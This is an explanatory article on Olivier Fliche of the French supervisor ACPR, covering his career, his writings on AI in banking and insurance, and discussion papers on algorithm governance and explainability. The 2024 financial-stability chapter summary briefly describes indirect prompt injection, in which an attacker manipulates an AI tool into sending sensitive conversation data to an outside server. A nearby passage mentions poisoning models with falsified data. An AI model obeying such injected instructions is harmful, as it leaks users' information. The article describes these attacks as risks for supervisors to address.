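# Olivier Fliche and the supervision of AI in French banking and insurance

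## Fliche's career at the French financial supervisor

Olivier Fliche is a senior official at the Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution (ACPR), which supervises banks and insurers in France. An engineer and actuary by training, he worked mostly on insurance supervision from 1994 to 2012, then moved to bank supervision and consumer protection. In July 2018 he took charge of the ACPR's Fintech-Innovation hub, which deals with innovative firms and studies new technology in finance. By March 2026 he was running a larger directorate for innovation, data and technological risks (DIDRIT, from its French initials), which now contains the hub.

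Fliche's work involves AI because banks and insurers use algorithms to help decide who gets a loan and what a policy costs. The EU AI Act, a regulation adopted in June 2024, places its strictest requirements short of a ban on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness and systems that assess and price a person's risk for life or health insurance. Emmanuelle Assouan, the ACPR's secretary general since March 2026, wrote in the ACPR's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) that she expected the authority to enforce the Act for high-risk systems in banking and insurance. The team assigned that task is in Fliche's directorate. Fliche is also a named author of articles on AI and, with colleagues, of two non-binding discussion papers that the ACPR published for consultation.

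### The ACPR and its two kinds of supervision

The ACPR is closely tied to the Banque de France, the French central bank. The bank's governor chairs the ACPR, the ACPR's budget is an annex to the bank's, and the bank provides its offices, computing and personnel management, according to the ACPR. The firms it supervises fund most of its budget through compulsory contributions. At the end of 2025 it supervised 653 firms in the banking sector and 628 in insurance and reinsurance, as well as many thousands of brokers and other intermediaries. A secretary general runs the ACPR's departments. The economy minister appoints the secretary general on a proposal from the ACPR's president, according to the ACPR's *Role and missions of the Secretary General*. All of Fliche's posts since 2010 have been in those departments.

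A separate body, the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), regulates financial markets. Its chair sits on the ACPR's supervisory college, the board that takes the main supervisory decisions, and the ACPR and AMF run a joint unit on sales practices. They need one because the same adviser may sell a saver both life insurance, which the ACPR oversees, and investment funds, which the AMF oversees. In 2025 the two authorities worked together on how advisers can ask customers about sustainable investment without using too many regulatory terms.

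Most of the ACPR's staff work on prudential supervision, which means checking that a firm can meet its obligations. They look at whether it has enough capital and ready cash, and whether its governance, internal controls and risk management are sound. According to the ACPR, French insurers held about two and a half times the required capital at the end of 2025. That year the authority published its inspectors' findings on how life insurers model surrenders, which are customers cashing in their policies. It had inspected these models because interest rates had moved so fast in 2022 and 2023.

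Conduct supervisors check whether firms treat their customers fairly. This work had an average of 84 full-time posts in 2025, compared with 577 for prudential supervision. Inspectors follow a product from its design to its sale, and their remit extends to more than 65,000 intermediaries. In 2025 they examined policies that promise to cover everyday bills after an illness or the loss of a job, and found conditions so strict that the cover did not always help people when they needed it. They also reviewed 176 advertisements for accident insurance from 15 insurers and found breaches in 75% of them. In particular, the advertisements did not make clear that the policy pays only if the injury has an outside cause.

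Fliche has directed both prudential and conduct supervision. An insurer can pass a prudential inspection and fail a conduct one, because a policy that rarely pays out does not harm the insurer's solvency but may be worth little to the person who bought it.

### From insurance inspector to conduct supervisor

The ACPR's press release of 20 June 2018, *Nathalie Beaudemoulin est nommée Directrice du Contrôle des Pratiques Commerciales*, gives the most exact account of Fliche's career up to that year. Fliche, then 47, had studied at the École Polytechnique, an elite engineering school, and at Sciences Po in Paris. He belonged to the Institut des Actuaires, the French professional body for actuaries, and held the rank of *ingénieur général des mines*, a senior grade in one of the French state's engineering corps.

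He started in 1994 as a *commissaire contrôleur*, or insurance inspector, at the Commission de contrôle des assurances, then the insurance supervisor. While there, he also worked on assignments for the Inspection générale des finances, the Finance Ministry's inspectorate, and the Cour des comptes, the national audit court. According to a later speaker biography, he began his career at the Finance Ministry, but in the ACPR's account the ministry appears only in connection with the assignments for its inspectorate.

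From 2001 to 2003 he was seconded to the European Commission as a national expert, where he worked on the beginnings of Solvency II, a reform of the EU's prudential rules for insurers. Solvency II ties the capital an insurer must hold to the risks it runs, and requires the insurer to assess those risks itself. An insurer may use its own model to calculate its capital requirement if the supervisor approves the model. *Décision n° 2023-SG-59 du 11 décembre 2023* (2023), an order on the organisation of the ACPR's departments, describes a specialist cell for examining such models. Insurance supervisors were thus used to assessing firms' complicated models before machine learning became a regulatory subject, though Fliche's official CV does not show that he approved any himself.

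In 2003 he became a *chef de brigade* (head of an inspection team) at the Autorité de contrôle des assurances et des mutuelles (ACAM), which supervised insurers and mutual societies. The Autorité de contrôle prudentiel, now the ACPR, was created in March 2010, and Fliche became director of its second insurance supervision directorate. Two years later he moved to the on-site inspection of banks, where he stayed until the summer of 2013. The ACPR gave no job title for this period.

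In August 2013 Fliche took over the directorate for the supervision of business practices, the ACPR's conduct arm, and stayed almost five years. From 2014 to 2016 he also coordinated the joint unit with the AMF. In its list of delegated signing powers, the ACPR (2018) authorised him to sign, in the secretary general's name, all acts and correspondence on the running of his departments. He still headed the directorate when he wrote a signed article on AI in 2018.

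### The Fintech-Innovation hub

On 1 July 2018 Fliche and Nathalie Beaudemoulin in effect swapped jobs. He took over the hub, which she had run since the ACPR created it in June 2016, and she took over conduct supervision. Beaudemoulin had come to the hub from the department that authorises banks and insurers, while Fliche came from inspection. His official CV lists no technology post before then.

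When it created the hub, the ACPR (2016) asked it to weigh the opportunities and risks of innovations and to propose any needed changes to regulation and supervisory practice. "Fintech" here means both new technology in financial services and the young firms that build a business on it, in lending, payments, crypto-assets or the sale of financial products.

Much of the hub's daily work is with those firms. A founder who wants to handle payments or sell insurance may need an authorisation or a registration from the ACPR. Staff at the hub explain which rules apply and put the founder in touch with the right directorate. The Authorisations Directorate, rather than the hub, handles the applications. A 2021 "fintech charter" commits the ACPR to response times. According to the ACPR, nearly 95 new contacts came in under the charter in 2025, and the hub answered questions about the rules within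 two weeks in 96% of cases.

The hub also runs the ACPR-AMF Fintech Forum with the markets regulator. The supervisors use the Forum to talk regularly with the fintech industry, through a yearly event and working groups. The event of 9 October 2025 covered quantum computing and digital sovereignty, and fintech firms could question experts from the two authorities on subjects such as crypto-assets, payments and money laundering. One working group studied smart contracts, programs on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger) that run automatically once a preset event occurs. People use them to offer financial services without the usual intermediaries. The group considered whether future regulation could introduce certification for these programs, and what audit methods and standards certifiers could use. The ACPR and the AMF held a public consultation on its conclusions and published a summary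 of the replies.

In 2025 the ACPR surveyed nine banking-sector institutions and 35 insurers about the AI systems they used or planned to use, including generative AI. It wanted to update its picture of the market as adoption accelerated. That year it also began work on the risks of quantum computing and possible remedies, including post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The ACPR listed both projects under the hub's heading but did not credit Fliche by name.

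The hub's work also covered suptech, the technology that a supervisor uses in its own work. In its December 2023 order, the ACPR charged the hub with promoting new tools among its staff, advanced data analysis in particular, and with coordinating this work where necessary with the Banque de France, the European Central Bank and the European agencies. According to an undated speaker biography on a French crowdfunding site (*Olivier Fliche*), Fliche was responsible for both the hub and the ACPR's suptech mission. By 2025 the ACPR had tested several uses of innovative technology and put them into service. It was also holding demonstrations of new tools for all its staff, and workshops on how to work with generative AI and what precautions to take.

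### From the hub to DIDRIT

Biographies and event programmes commonly introduce Fliche as head of the hub. That was right for seven years, and it is now out of date. The ACPR (2024) showed him as the hub's director in its organisation chart of 2 September 2024. The ACPR (2025) did so again in its chart of June 2025, where the hub was still a unit of its own, outside any directorate. A few weeks later Nathalie Aufauvre, the secretary general at the time, reorganised the departments. In the ACPR's *Décision n° 2025-SG-21 du 10 juillet 2025* (2025) she placed the hub inside a new directorate, DIDRIT, whose job is to support all the others on innovation, technological risk, methods and data. It has three units:

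- The Fintech-Innovation hub keeps its earlier tasks: receiving innovative firms, studying innovation in the sector and promoting it within the ACPR.
- The technological risks monitoring division works mainly under two EU regulations. One is DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to the computer systems of financial firms since January 2025. For DORA the division follows cyber incidents, takes part in joint European oversight of critical IT suppliers, and helps with tests in which specialists try to break into a firm's systems. The other is the AI Act, for which it handles market surveillance, coordination with other authorities in France and Europe, and advice to inspectors on method.
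- The data quality and methodology division develops working methods for supervisors and tracks errors in the data that firms report.

The hub and most of the methodology work already existed: Isabelle Barre headed the ACPR's quality and methods service in June 2025 and the data quality and methodology division by March 2026. The technological risks division was new and busy from the start. Financial firms reported nearly 200 major IT incidents to the ACPR in 2025, of which about 60% involved an outside IT supplier and some 15% were malicious. Under the reorganisation, the hub continues to study AI while another team prepares to supervise it. Fliche is in charge of both as director of DIDRIT.

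It is unclear when he was appointed director of DIDRIT. The October 2025 Fintech Forum programme still listed him under his hub title, three months after the reorganisation. The ACPR (2026) named him as director in its chart of 20 March 2026. He probably took up the post between those two dates, though he may have done so as early as July 2025 if the Forum's organisers kept the title that the industry knew.

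It is also unclear who now runs the hub. In its March 2026 chart, the ACPR named Barre as head of data quality and methodology and Romain Verges as head of technological risks monitoring, but named no one for the hub. Fliche may still have been running it himself, or the job may have been vacant. The missing name is weak evidence either way, because the ACPR also named no head for a few inspection teams.

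The ACPR most recently listed Fliche among its directors in May 2026, in its annual report. On 22 June, Assouan replaced the 2025 order with the ACPR's *Décision n° 2026-C-28 du 22 juin 2026* (2026). She kept DIDRIT's three units and tasks the same, but orders of this kind do not name the directors.

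## His signed articles and public speaking on AI

Fliche published two articles of his own that deal with AI in *Enjeux numériques*, a journal on digital issues in the *Annales des Mines* series. In March 2018, as head of conduct supervision, he asked whether the rules protecting bank and insurance customers were adequate for software that learns how to sell. In December 2023, as head of the Fintech-Innovation hub, he asked how financial regulation as a whole should respond to new technology. By then he was more concerned about people trusting a machine they do not understand than about firms exploiting their customers.

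### The 2018 article: software that learns to sell

Banks and insurers made little use of AI when Fliche wrote *Intelligence artificielle et règles de protection de la clientèle dans la banque* (2018). The EU's three financial supervisory authorities had recently consulted the market on big data, and the replies showed that firms saw AI as a later addition to their data analysis. Fliche thought the sector might be underestimating AI. He argued that a machine that could understand ordinary language and learn from its past dealings with customers was bound to be used in selling financial products and advising people after the sale.

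Fliche's argument starts with the risks that insurers take over from their customers and that banks take on, for example, when they lend. A firm has to know these risks to do business, and he held that it knows them better than its customers do. Conduct supervisors call this information asymmetry. He noted that actuaries, his own profession, usually use the term for the reverse, when the customer knows something about the risk that the insurer has yet to find out.

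AI widens the firm's lead, in his account, because it allows the firm to estimate each customer's risks more finely and to follow them over time. A firm could abuse this by excluding from a policy the risks that it alone knows to be the most significant, or by charging prices that bear no relation to the risks it covers. (In the English translation, *Artificial intelligence and customer protection in the banking and insurance industries*, Noal Mellott wrote "most probable" instead of "most significant". That narrows the point, since a rare risk can also be significant if it is costly.)

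A firm could also use AI to learn an individual customer's behavioural biases, which are predictable errors of judgement such as accepting whatever option a form suggests. Fliche called this a powerful lever for getting the customer to accept a completely unbalanced deal. He warned that the practice, taken to its extreme, would ruin trust in the sector and end its usefulness to society. That may not deter an individual firm, though, because it keeps the profit from such sales while its competitors share the loss of trust.

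At first sight, Fliche thought the existing rules were adequate. EU law already assumes that the firm knows more than the customer, and requires it to deal fairly and look after the customer's interests. But he had doubts about the detailed rules, which divide the work between a product's designer and its distributor. The designer must identify categories of customers and build a product that suits their needs, a duty that regulators call product governance. The distributor must advise the customer or explain the product, and check that it meets that customer's needs or, for a loan, that the customer can afford it. The two must also exchange information. The designer gives the distributor the product's specifications, finds out whether the product is reaching the right people, and corrects it if not.

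Fliche then imagined a fully automated sale run by self-learning software. After each sale, the software adjusts the product's features and the customers it targets. It also revises its explanations based on the points that earlier customers found hard to understand.

He did not give details, but an invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose an insurer sells cover against loss of income after an illness. Under the ordinary rules, the designer might aim the policy at self-employed people and set a 90-day waiting period before it pays. A broker would check that each customer could live on savings for those 90 days. If many could not, the broker would tell the designer, who could shorten the wait. An inspector could compare the written target market with the list of actual buyers.

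Suppose that software does all of this. It finds that salaried employees also buy the policy if the price is a little lower and the waiting period is 120 days, so it starts offering them that version, though many already have sick pay from their employer. It also finds that fewer people drop out when it mentions the waiting period late in the conversation. By the end of the week there are hundreds of versions of the policy. The inspector has no stable target market to compare with the buyers, and there is no separate distributor who might have caught a bad fit.

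The explanations are the hardest part to supervise. If a new wording raises sales, the figures don't show whether it helped customers understand the waiting period or kept them from noticing it.

Fliche argued that supervisors protect customers by checking procedures, and that these procedures, even when people carry them out, resemble deterministic algorithms, which always follow the same steps. A self-learning sales system has no such fixed procedure. If such systems became common, he suggested, lawmakers should reword the rules to preserve their aim. They could require that both the programming and the machine's learning take account of the customer's interests, and adapt the rules on conflicts of interest to decisions made by machines. Regulation would then move from "product governance" to "algorithm governance". Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020) later used the second phrase in the title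 of their discussion paper, *Gouvernance des algorithmes d’intelligence artificielle dans le secteur financier*.

Algorithm governance raises the question of auditability, or whether anyone can check how these algorithms work and whether a firm governs them effectively. On this question, Fliche only referred readers to a 2016 report for the economy minister.

This leaves a large gap in the proposal. A duty to take account of customers' interests has little effect on a self-learning system unless someone can measure those interests. In the income-cover example, the insurer could count the claims it refuses, but those counts may arrive years after the sale, while sales figures arrive at once. Software that learns from the sales figures will get better at selling, whether or not the policies are any use. Fliche also did not discuss a simpler remedy. Supervisors could allow the system to learn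 only between releases, so that each version stays fixed long enough for the firm to test it and an inspector to examine it. This would preserve much of the old separation between designing and selling.

The case is more realistic now than it was in 2018. In a September 2026 speech, Denis Beau (2026) of the Banque de France said that AI had until recently assisted humans but could now take initiatives and act. He said companies were developing agents that carry out increasingly complex tasks on their own. An agent that conducts a whole sale fits that description, though it would need more freedom to redesign the policy during the sale.

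### Exclusion, and AI in the customer's hands

Fliche also worried in 2018 that some people would lose access to insurance. Insurers compete by dividing customers into ever finer groups, so people with low risks pay less while others face higher prices or are refused. He pointed out that this problem is old and that France already had remedies for parts of it, including a right to a bank account, a central pricing office for motor insurance, and the AERAS agreement for borrowers with serious health risks. AI would let firms divide customers even more finely and would make the causes of exclusion harder to identify. He wrote that regulation could correct the results on particular points if algorithm governance did not make them socially acceptable.

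His claim about hidden causes now has some support. The ACPR's *Encadrement et surveillance de l’IA dans le secteur financier* (2026), the slides from an industry meeting, includes an example from motor insurance, in which 8.94% of men and 8.20% of women report a claim. A model that leaves out gender and uses only two other variables still shows a marked difference between the sexes. With ten variables, the model almost reconstructs gender. The example concerns discrimination, which Fliche had set aside as a problem common to all industries, but an insurer could similarly lose track of why its model turns certain people down.

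Fliche worried both that prices would move closer to each person's risk if insurers competed on ever finer estimates, and that prices would bear no relation to risk. Both could happen to different people, since customers who compare offers may pay according to their risk while those who never do may pay too much. A rule that tied prices to risk would reduce the overcharging but make exclusion worse. Fliche did not say how he would balance the two.

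He ended by asking whether AI might eventually solve the problems it had created. If everyone had easy access to AI tools free of commercial bias, customers could use them to reduce the firm's advantage. He described the absence of commercial bias as the strong assumption. It still is, because although chatbots are now widely available, a company that runs one could earn commissions from insurers.

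Even an impartial assistant would help people more with understanding their contract than with knowing their own risk. It could find an exclusion buried in a policy or compare several quotes, but the insurer would still hold the claims records of thousands of similar customers. Fliche's original worry was that the insurer knew more about risk than its customers did.

### The 2023 article: what humans can control

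In *La règlementation face à la révolution numérique du secteur financier* (2023), Fliche began by observing that the most disruptive forecasts of the late 2010s had not come true, namely that nimbler firms would take over customer relationships and that large technology companies would move into finance. Many new payment firms had appeared and a few fintechs had done well, but they had not transformed the sector. The large technology companies had not really entered it, in France or in Europe generally. Banks had responded by improving their own online services, and in many places their AI prototypes had given way to working tools for customer relations, risk assessment and the fight against money laundering. Fliche qualified his assessment with "to date", and he expected generative AI to open up new uses.

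His evidence came largely from regular contact with fintechs and from ACPR surveys in 2017 and 2021, which asked established firms about their digital strategies. These firms can reliably describe what they have built, but are probably less able to judge how exposed they are. In 2018 Fliche expected the race between banks and technology giants over smartphone payments to be repeated with AI. By 2023 the giants had not become bankers, but they could still gain power over banks by supplying the AI that banks depend on. Counting new competitors would not reveal that kind of power.

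The rest of the article is about regulation. Fliche wrote that the rules specific to banking and insurance were for a long time almost exclusively prudential. Customer protection rules were added after the 2008 financial crisis, and he thought digital technology now made a new generation of rules necessary. His first example was the EU's DORA regulation. Earlier laws had often dealt with IT risk by requiring firms to hold capital against it, whereas DORA sets requirements for preventing, detecting, containing and recovering from incidents.

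Fliche's next example was AI. When a firm hands underwriting or risk management to an algorithm, the traditional questions about internal controls arise in a new form. He focused on explainability and the interaction between people and machines. He asked whether anyone would be satisfied if an employee or a customer based a decision on a recommendation they trusted but had not understood. He cited an experiment, run in partnership with the ACPR, in which conversational explanations could increase people's trust in a plainly wrong recommendation.

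Generative AI made the problem larger because it had entered fields that had belonged to humans. Fliche wrote that it called for a fundamental review of what humans can and must control, in finance and well beyond it. He did not say what the review should conclude. Humans may also be unable to control everything they must. For example, a law might require a credit officer to approve every automated recommendation, but an officer who sees 200 a day will probably approve most without much thought. The experiment he cited suggests that explaining each recommendation would not necessarily help.

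According to the ACPR, the European Commission's later draft guidelines on the AI Act make a system's intended purpose the only test of whether it is high-risk, regardless of whether a human is involved. A lender therefore could not avoid the strict rules by adding an employee at the end of an automated credit assessment. It remains hard to decide how much control that employee should have.

Fliche's last example was decentralised finance, in which smart contracts provide financial services, in extreme cases with no person or company responsible for them. He expected traditional financial rules to combine with more technological ones and certification to become more common, noting that the future AI Act already promoted it. He acknowledged that certification posed many theoretical and practical problems, but did not list them. He said supervisors would have to solve these while building up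 their technical skills.

Fliche's own 2018 example illustrates one difficulty with certification. A certifier examines a system at a given moment, and self-learning sales software may behave differently a week later. The certifier could instead approve the training process and limits on what the software may change, but that would be closer to auditing the firm's governance than to testing a product. Standards for selling are also harder to write than standards for computer resilience. An examiner can test directly whether a bank can restore its data from a backup, but finding out whether an explanation misleads people requires studying the people who received it.

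Fliche grew less confident in the existing rules between the two articles. In 2018 he considered them broadly adequate for the technology of the time, but in 2023 he wrote that new forms of finance called for a deep change in regulation. In the second article he did not mention the split between designer and distributor, exclusion, or the hope that customers might have their own AI tools. He used the phrase "algorithm governance" only when citing the 2020 paper.

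His move from conduct supervision to the hub and the wider subject of the second article probably explain part of the change. He also had better evidence by then, since in 2018 he was reasoning from a hypothetical case. But explainability does not resolve his original concern, because a customer may understand an algorithm's recommendation perfectly and still buy a policy whose exclusions the insurer chose using knowledge that only it had.

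### The 2024 chapter on financial stability

In June 2024 the Banque de France published a chapter on AI and the financial system that Fliche wrote with Claire Brousse, Jules Joyez and Julien Uri. It deals mainly with threats to the financial system as a whole, but also covers bias, errors and opaque models. Because all four signed the chapter, none of its arguments can be credited to Fliche in particular.

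The first threat was procyclicality, the tendency of market participants to amplify rises and falls. If many investors use similar models, those models may recommend selling the same asset at once. The price then falls, which prompts other models to recommend selling too, and the decline can become very fast. Firms short of cash may then have to sell other assets, which spreads the trouble to other markets. Models trained on past data may also perform badly in a crisis, because extreme events are rare in the data.

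A second threat was concentration, since banks that rely on the same few AI suppliers could all have to stop work if one failed. Brousse and colleagues cited estimates that OpenAI then had 39% of the generative AI market and Microsoft 30%, with Amazon and Google far behind. They added that large banks can afford to develop AI more easily than small ones, so the financial sector could also become more concentrated.

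They also expected generative AI to help cyberattackers. It can write personalised phishing emails in many languages without spelling mistakes, imitate a voice, and produce or correct malicious code. In a newer attack called indirect prompt injection, an attacker manipulates an AI tool into collecting sensitive information from a conversation and sending it to an outside server. They noted that defenders can also use AI to detect intrusions and simulate attacks.

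The last group of risks came from deliberate misuse, especially deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or videos. In February 2024 fraudsters used the face and voice of the governor of Romania's central bank to promote a fraudulent investment. According to the chapter, a convincing fake about a bank could set off a run on its deposits. It cited the American regional bank failures of March 2023, when messages on social media accelerated withdrawals. That episode is good evidence of how fast depositors can react, but it does not show that a deepfake would have the same effect.

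Most of the argument about financial stability is conditional. Brousse and colleagues described plausible mechanisms but gave no case in which AI had caused a financial crisis, and said the effects would depend on how, and how widely, firms adopted it. They were firmer in recommending that firms assign responsibility for an AI system from its development to its results, and that supervisors prepare to audit such systems, starting with those that pose the greatest risk to financial stability, consumers or the fight against money laundering. Supervisors would need technical skills and an audit method designed for AI, and experiments, perhaps with private firms, could help them learn faster. Six years earlier, Fliche had raised the question of auditability without answering it.

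### Conferences and panels

Fliche has also appeared at several ACPR events, more often as a host or moderator than as a speaker on AI. The programmes show his planned roles, and for only one event, published slides give some idea of what he presented.

Fliche spoke at the ACPR's conference of 4 December 2019 at the Palais Brongniart in Paris (ACPR slides, 2019). According to the programme, *Faciliter l'innovation*, he had 20 minutes to review the authority's work with innovative firms. His slides report that it had held more than 500 one-to-one exchanges and had taken part in more than 30 events that year. None of the slides dealt with AI. Su Yang, a colleague at the hub, moderated the panel on AI and supervision later that afternoon. An ACPR page (2019) links to a recording of the conference.

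The ACPR (2020) listed Fliche as a speaker on a panel at the 2020 Fintech Forum about how to make progress with big data and AI in a regulated sector. The other speakers came from the AI software company Dataiku, the French data protection authority and the statistics school ENSAE.

Fliche was scheduled to moderate the panel on quantum computing at the October 2025 Forum. Its theme was whether the technology would drive innovation in finance or threaten the sector's cryptography (ACPR, 2025). The panellists included the Banque de France's head of information systems and specialists from France's cybersecurity agency, the banking group BPCE and the London Clearing House. Charles Moussy of the AMF was scheduled to moderate the panel on digital sovereignty, which included a speaker from the French AI company Mistral.

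The most recent AI event to list Fliche as a speaker was on 1 July 2026, when the ACPR met the industry to discuss the supervision of AI. Members of his directorate presented the latest changes to the AI Act, and the programme also covered audit methods, fairness and explainability. Fliche was to give the conclusion, and the slide for it shows only his name and title.

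## The 2018 and 2020 discussion papers with Su Yang and Laurent Dupont

Fliche's most detailed published work on AI is the two consultative discussion papers he wrote with colleagues at the Fintech-Innovation hub. He and Su Yang signed the first in December 2018, nine months after his article on customer protection. Laurent Dupont joined them for the second, in June 2020. Both papers list the authors alphabetically, and no chapter is signed separately, so readers cannot tell which ideas were Fliche's. Yang sat with him on the task force behind the first paper, and Dupont alone signed the analysis of the replies to the second.

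### The 2018 paper

The ACPR set up the task force in early 2018, after its studies of digital technology found many AI projects in banks and insurers. Its members came from firms such as BNP Paribas and AXA, from fintechs and trade federations, and from public bodies including the AMF, the data protection authority (CNIL) and Tracfin, which handles reports of suspected money laundering. The hub sent them three questionnaires. *Intelligence artificielle* (Fliche and Yang, 2018) combined the answers with work by other authorities in France and abroad.

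Fliche and Yang limited their definition of AI to machine learning, meaning programs that find relationships in data and use them to make predictions. This mostly excluded software that only automates repetitive office tasks. The distinction matters to a supervisor because, in their example, a credit-risk model that keeps adjusting its own estimates of default would disrupt the existing rules on validating models and reporting changes to them.

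The most common uses were chatbots, voice assistants and tools that sort customers' emails. Anti-fraud tools were already fairly mature, and some insurers were using AI to trace the beneficiaries of unclaimed life policies. The ACPR's inspectors had also found machine learning in insurers' internal capital models. For these models, the authority advised using simple, robust algorithms so that the board responsible for approving them could understand them.

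Fliche and Yang expected that AI would not be used before 2020 in activities that strongly affect customers, such as credit scoring and advice. Yet in another passage they reported that some lenders already claimed to score borrowers with it. But at the large banking group that later took part in the hub's credit workshop, the new lending models were still running alongside the traditional one.

Bias was the first risk they discussed. A lender that uses a borrower's *département* (a French administrative district) may give lower scores to everyone in a poor area, deepening inequality. They thought AI would aggravate existing cybersecurity weaknesses more than create new ones, though attackers could feed a model falsified data to distort its results.

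Fliche and Yang also worried about dependence on a few technology companies. Amazon had 40% of the world cloud market by the figures they cited, and many of the firms they consulted were considering renting AI as a service. Banks are used to being the stronger party when they outsource work. They questioned whether the outsourcing rules would remain effective once the supplier had more power than the bank and understood the technology better.

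Supervisors first had to work out minimum standards for governing algorithms, including ways to prove them reliable and to explain them. Some task force members wanted a code of conduct, while others thought it premature. In the longer term, supervisors would have to watch whether the market concentrated around a few technology suppliers, broke up into many niche firms, or did both at once. They would also need to train their staff, work more closely with the CNIL and use AI themselves.

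Fliche and Yang were wary of relying on a human to check the results. An employee who overrules an algorithm takes on more responsibility than one who agrees with it. People can spot glaring errors but may miss a slight bias that runs through every case. Employees may also give a customer reasons unrelated to how the algorithm reached its result.

The consultation drew 36 written replies from firms, trade associations, technology suppliers, consultancies and foreign central banks. According to the ACPR's *Intelligence artificielle* (2019), an unsigned analysis of those replies, respondents broadly accepted the list of uses and the accounts of bias and cyber risk. They disagreed sharply about the definition of AI. The ACPR kept its definition, arguing that the ability to learn was the right test for identifying the issues that concern a supervisor.

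Respondents also disagreed about explainability. Some thought a given family of algorithms could be explained, while others said that the same family, used for the same purpose, could never be fully explained. Nobody defined the term, though the questionnaire had asked for a definition. The answers to a question about how people change their behaviour around algorithms were mostly about jobs, and the ACPR admitted that it had probably worded the question unclearly.

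Very few respondents thought bias unimportant as long as AI improved scoring. The ACPR called that view incomplete and risky in the medium term. Most respondents opposed new regulation but were open to guidance on the existing rules. Some suggested a regulatory sandbox, an arrangement in which firms usually test products under special conditions. The ACPR replied that the term was vague and that France's practice of applying rules proportionately already worked well enough for new firms. It was willing to run experiments that needed no exemption from the rules, and gave its new AI workshops as an example.

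### The workshops

The hub had called for volunteers in March 2019. It promised that the workshops would not be inspections or have supervisory consequences, and it barred the firms from claiming ACPR approval for their algorithms. In the main workshops, data scientists from both sides discussed methods, ran experiments and analysed the firm's code. Dupont and colleagues described five projects without naming the firms. Volunteers probably brought projects they were comfortable showing, so the five are useful as illustrations but may not represent the market.

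Two projects were in financial security, the area that includes AML-CFT. In the first, a bank screened payment messages against lists of people and countries under sanctions. A rule-based tool raised alerts, a first team sorted them, and a second team of compliance specialists handled the difficult ones. The bank's neural network sent the most sensitive alerts straight to the specialists, which cut the first team's workload by about 10%. Some first-team staff continued to label messages in parallel so that the bank could see what the model missed and have fresh training data.

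Another bank was looking for suspicious transactions that its rules had missed. Adding a machine-learning model doubled the share of alerts that led to a report of suspected money laundering. This bank did not have staff label transactions in parallel, because it thought any sample large enough to include useful examples of missed cases would be too big to review. It therefore had less evidence about what its model missed.

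The credit workshop had two parts. A banking group had built a model for household-equipment loans so that applicants could get an answer in under five minutes. It improved only slightly on the old model's Gini score, which measures how well a model separates good borrowers from bad ones. Elsewhere in the group the gain reached 23 percentage points, but the original model there had been weak.

A consultancy took a different approach to credit, first building a conventional statistical model and then training hundreds of more complex ones to find the groups of borrowers that the conventional model misjudged. A human expert turned those findings into a few simple rules and added them to the conventional model. The bank's staff could therefore read the model that scored its borrowers, even though machine learning was used to design it.

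### Four criteria and four levels of explanation

Dupont and colleagues used this work to derive four criteria for an algorithm: data management, performance, stability and explainability. In the French text they called these principles of both development and evaluation, while the official English summary, the ACPR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, uses "criteria". A firm usually cannot maximise all four at once, because the most accurate model may be hard to explain.

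Data management covers the data and every step that processes it. Suppose an insurer uses AI to choose which customers its sales staff should call first. EU rules allow it to select customers based on their need for the policy, but not on how easily they can afford it. Need is hard for an algorithm to measure, so the insurer will probably use more data, some of which may correlate with wealth. Dupont and colleagues found that only a few firms had begun to look for biases in their models.

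Performance can mean accurate predictions or good business results. The authors warned that revenue from insurance sales was very probably an unsuitable target for an algorithm, because it would build in the conflicts of interest that regulation is meant to prevent. This warning partly addresses the problem of self-learning sales software that Fliche had raised in 2018, but it leaves open what an insurer should measure instead.

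A model is stable if its quality lasts. It can deteriorate because the world changes or because real customers differ from those in the test data. Retraining can also cause problems, since the new version may give the same customer a different answer, and the firm may be unable to reproduce a decision that the customer disputes. The authors suggested retraining less often or, failing that, archiving every version.

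For explainability, they proposed four levels:

| Level | Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation | What does the algorithm do, and what is it for? | Observe its results, or describe the algorithm and its data |
| 2. Justification | Why does it give this result? | Simplify a more technical explanation, or train the algorithm to produce reasons |
| 3. Approximation | How does it work? | Apply explanatory methods to the model and analyse its structure |
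| 4. Replication | How can one prove that it works correctly? | Review the code line by line, along with all the data and settings |

The level describes the explanation, not the algorithm. A firm could explain a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) at level 4 by setting out every branch, or at level 1 by saying only that it is a decision tree and listing its variables. The authors did not keep to this strictly, and in their chapter on audit they classified algorithms by the highest level each could reach.

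Level 4, replication, is hard to achieve even for simple models, because they rely on outside software libraries that an auditor may be unable to inspect. Some firms had addressed replication at the design stage by writing the same algorithm in several programming languages.

The level required depends on the audience and on the risk. Customers need something simple, internal controllers need to know whether the process meets its business aims, and auditors need technical detail that is faithful to the model. Dupont and colleagues suggested these levels for four uses:

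| Use of AI | Suggested level for each audience |
|---|---|
| Offers to settle insurance claims | Customer 1, internal controller 2, auditor 3 |
| Pre-filled insurance quotes | Customer 2, internal controller or auditor 3 |
| Calculation of solvency ratios | Board 2, model validation team 4 |
| Alerts for freezing assets | Compliance analyst 1, controller of the algorithm 2, auditor 3 |

The two insurance uses show how the level of explanation depends on risk, even when the audience is the same. The authors saw a customer's dissatisfaction with a claims offer as an operational risk for the insurer. With a quote, the insurer could breach its duty to advise, so they thought the customer should have a fuller explanation.

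### A pre-filled home insurance quote

The customer protection workshop studied the second of these uses. An insurer wanted to sell home insurance to people who already had another policy with it, such as motor cover. Its model fills in a quote with an indicative starting price. It predicts, in order, whether the customer lives in a house or a flat, whether they own or rent, the number of rooms, whether they want cover for valuables, and the year of construction. Each prediction feeds into the next. The inputs include official neighbourhood statistics, commercial data on buildings, and the customer's postal and email addresses.

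The project looked fairly simple on three of the criteria. For the first three predictions, the insurer's team classified 90% correctly, allowing an error of one room. Stability was not a concern, since housing data changes slowly. For data management, the insurer had to make sure that the model neither used variables forbidden in insurance pricing nor inferred them from others.

Explainability was harder. In the authors' table, the customer needs level 2, because the insurer must give reasons for the product it proposes. For example, the insurer might explain that the quote assumes a flat because most homes near the customer's address are flats. Controllers and auditors need level 3, because they have to find out whether the model's errors follow a pattern or discriminate against some customers, which the reasons for one quote would not show.

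The insurer saw little need to explain individual predictions to customers. Instead, a pop-up window told them to check the quote and correct any mistakes. That makes sense for the number of rooms, which customers know more accurately than any model can predict. But an error they overlook could become a false declaration and lead to a dispute when they make a claim.

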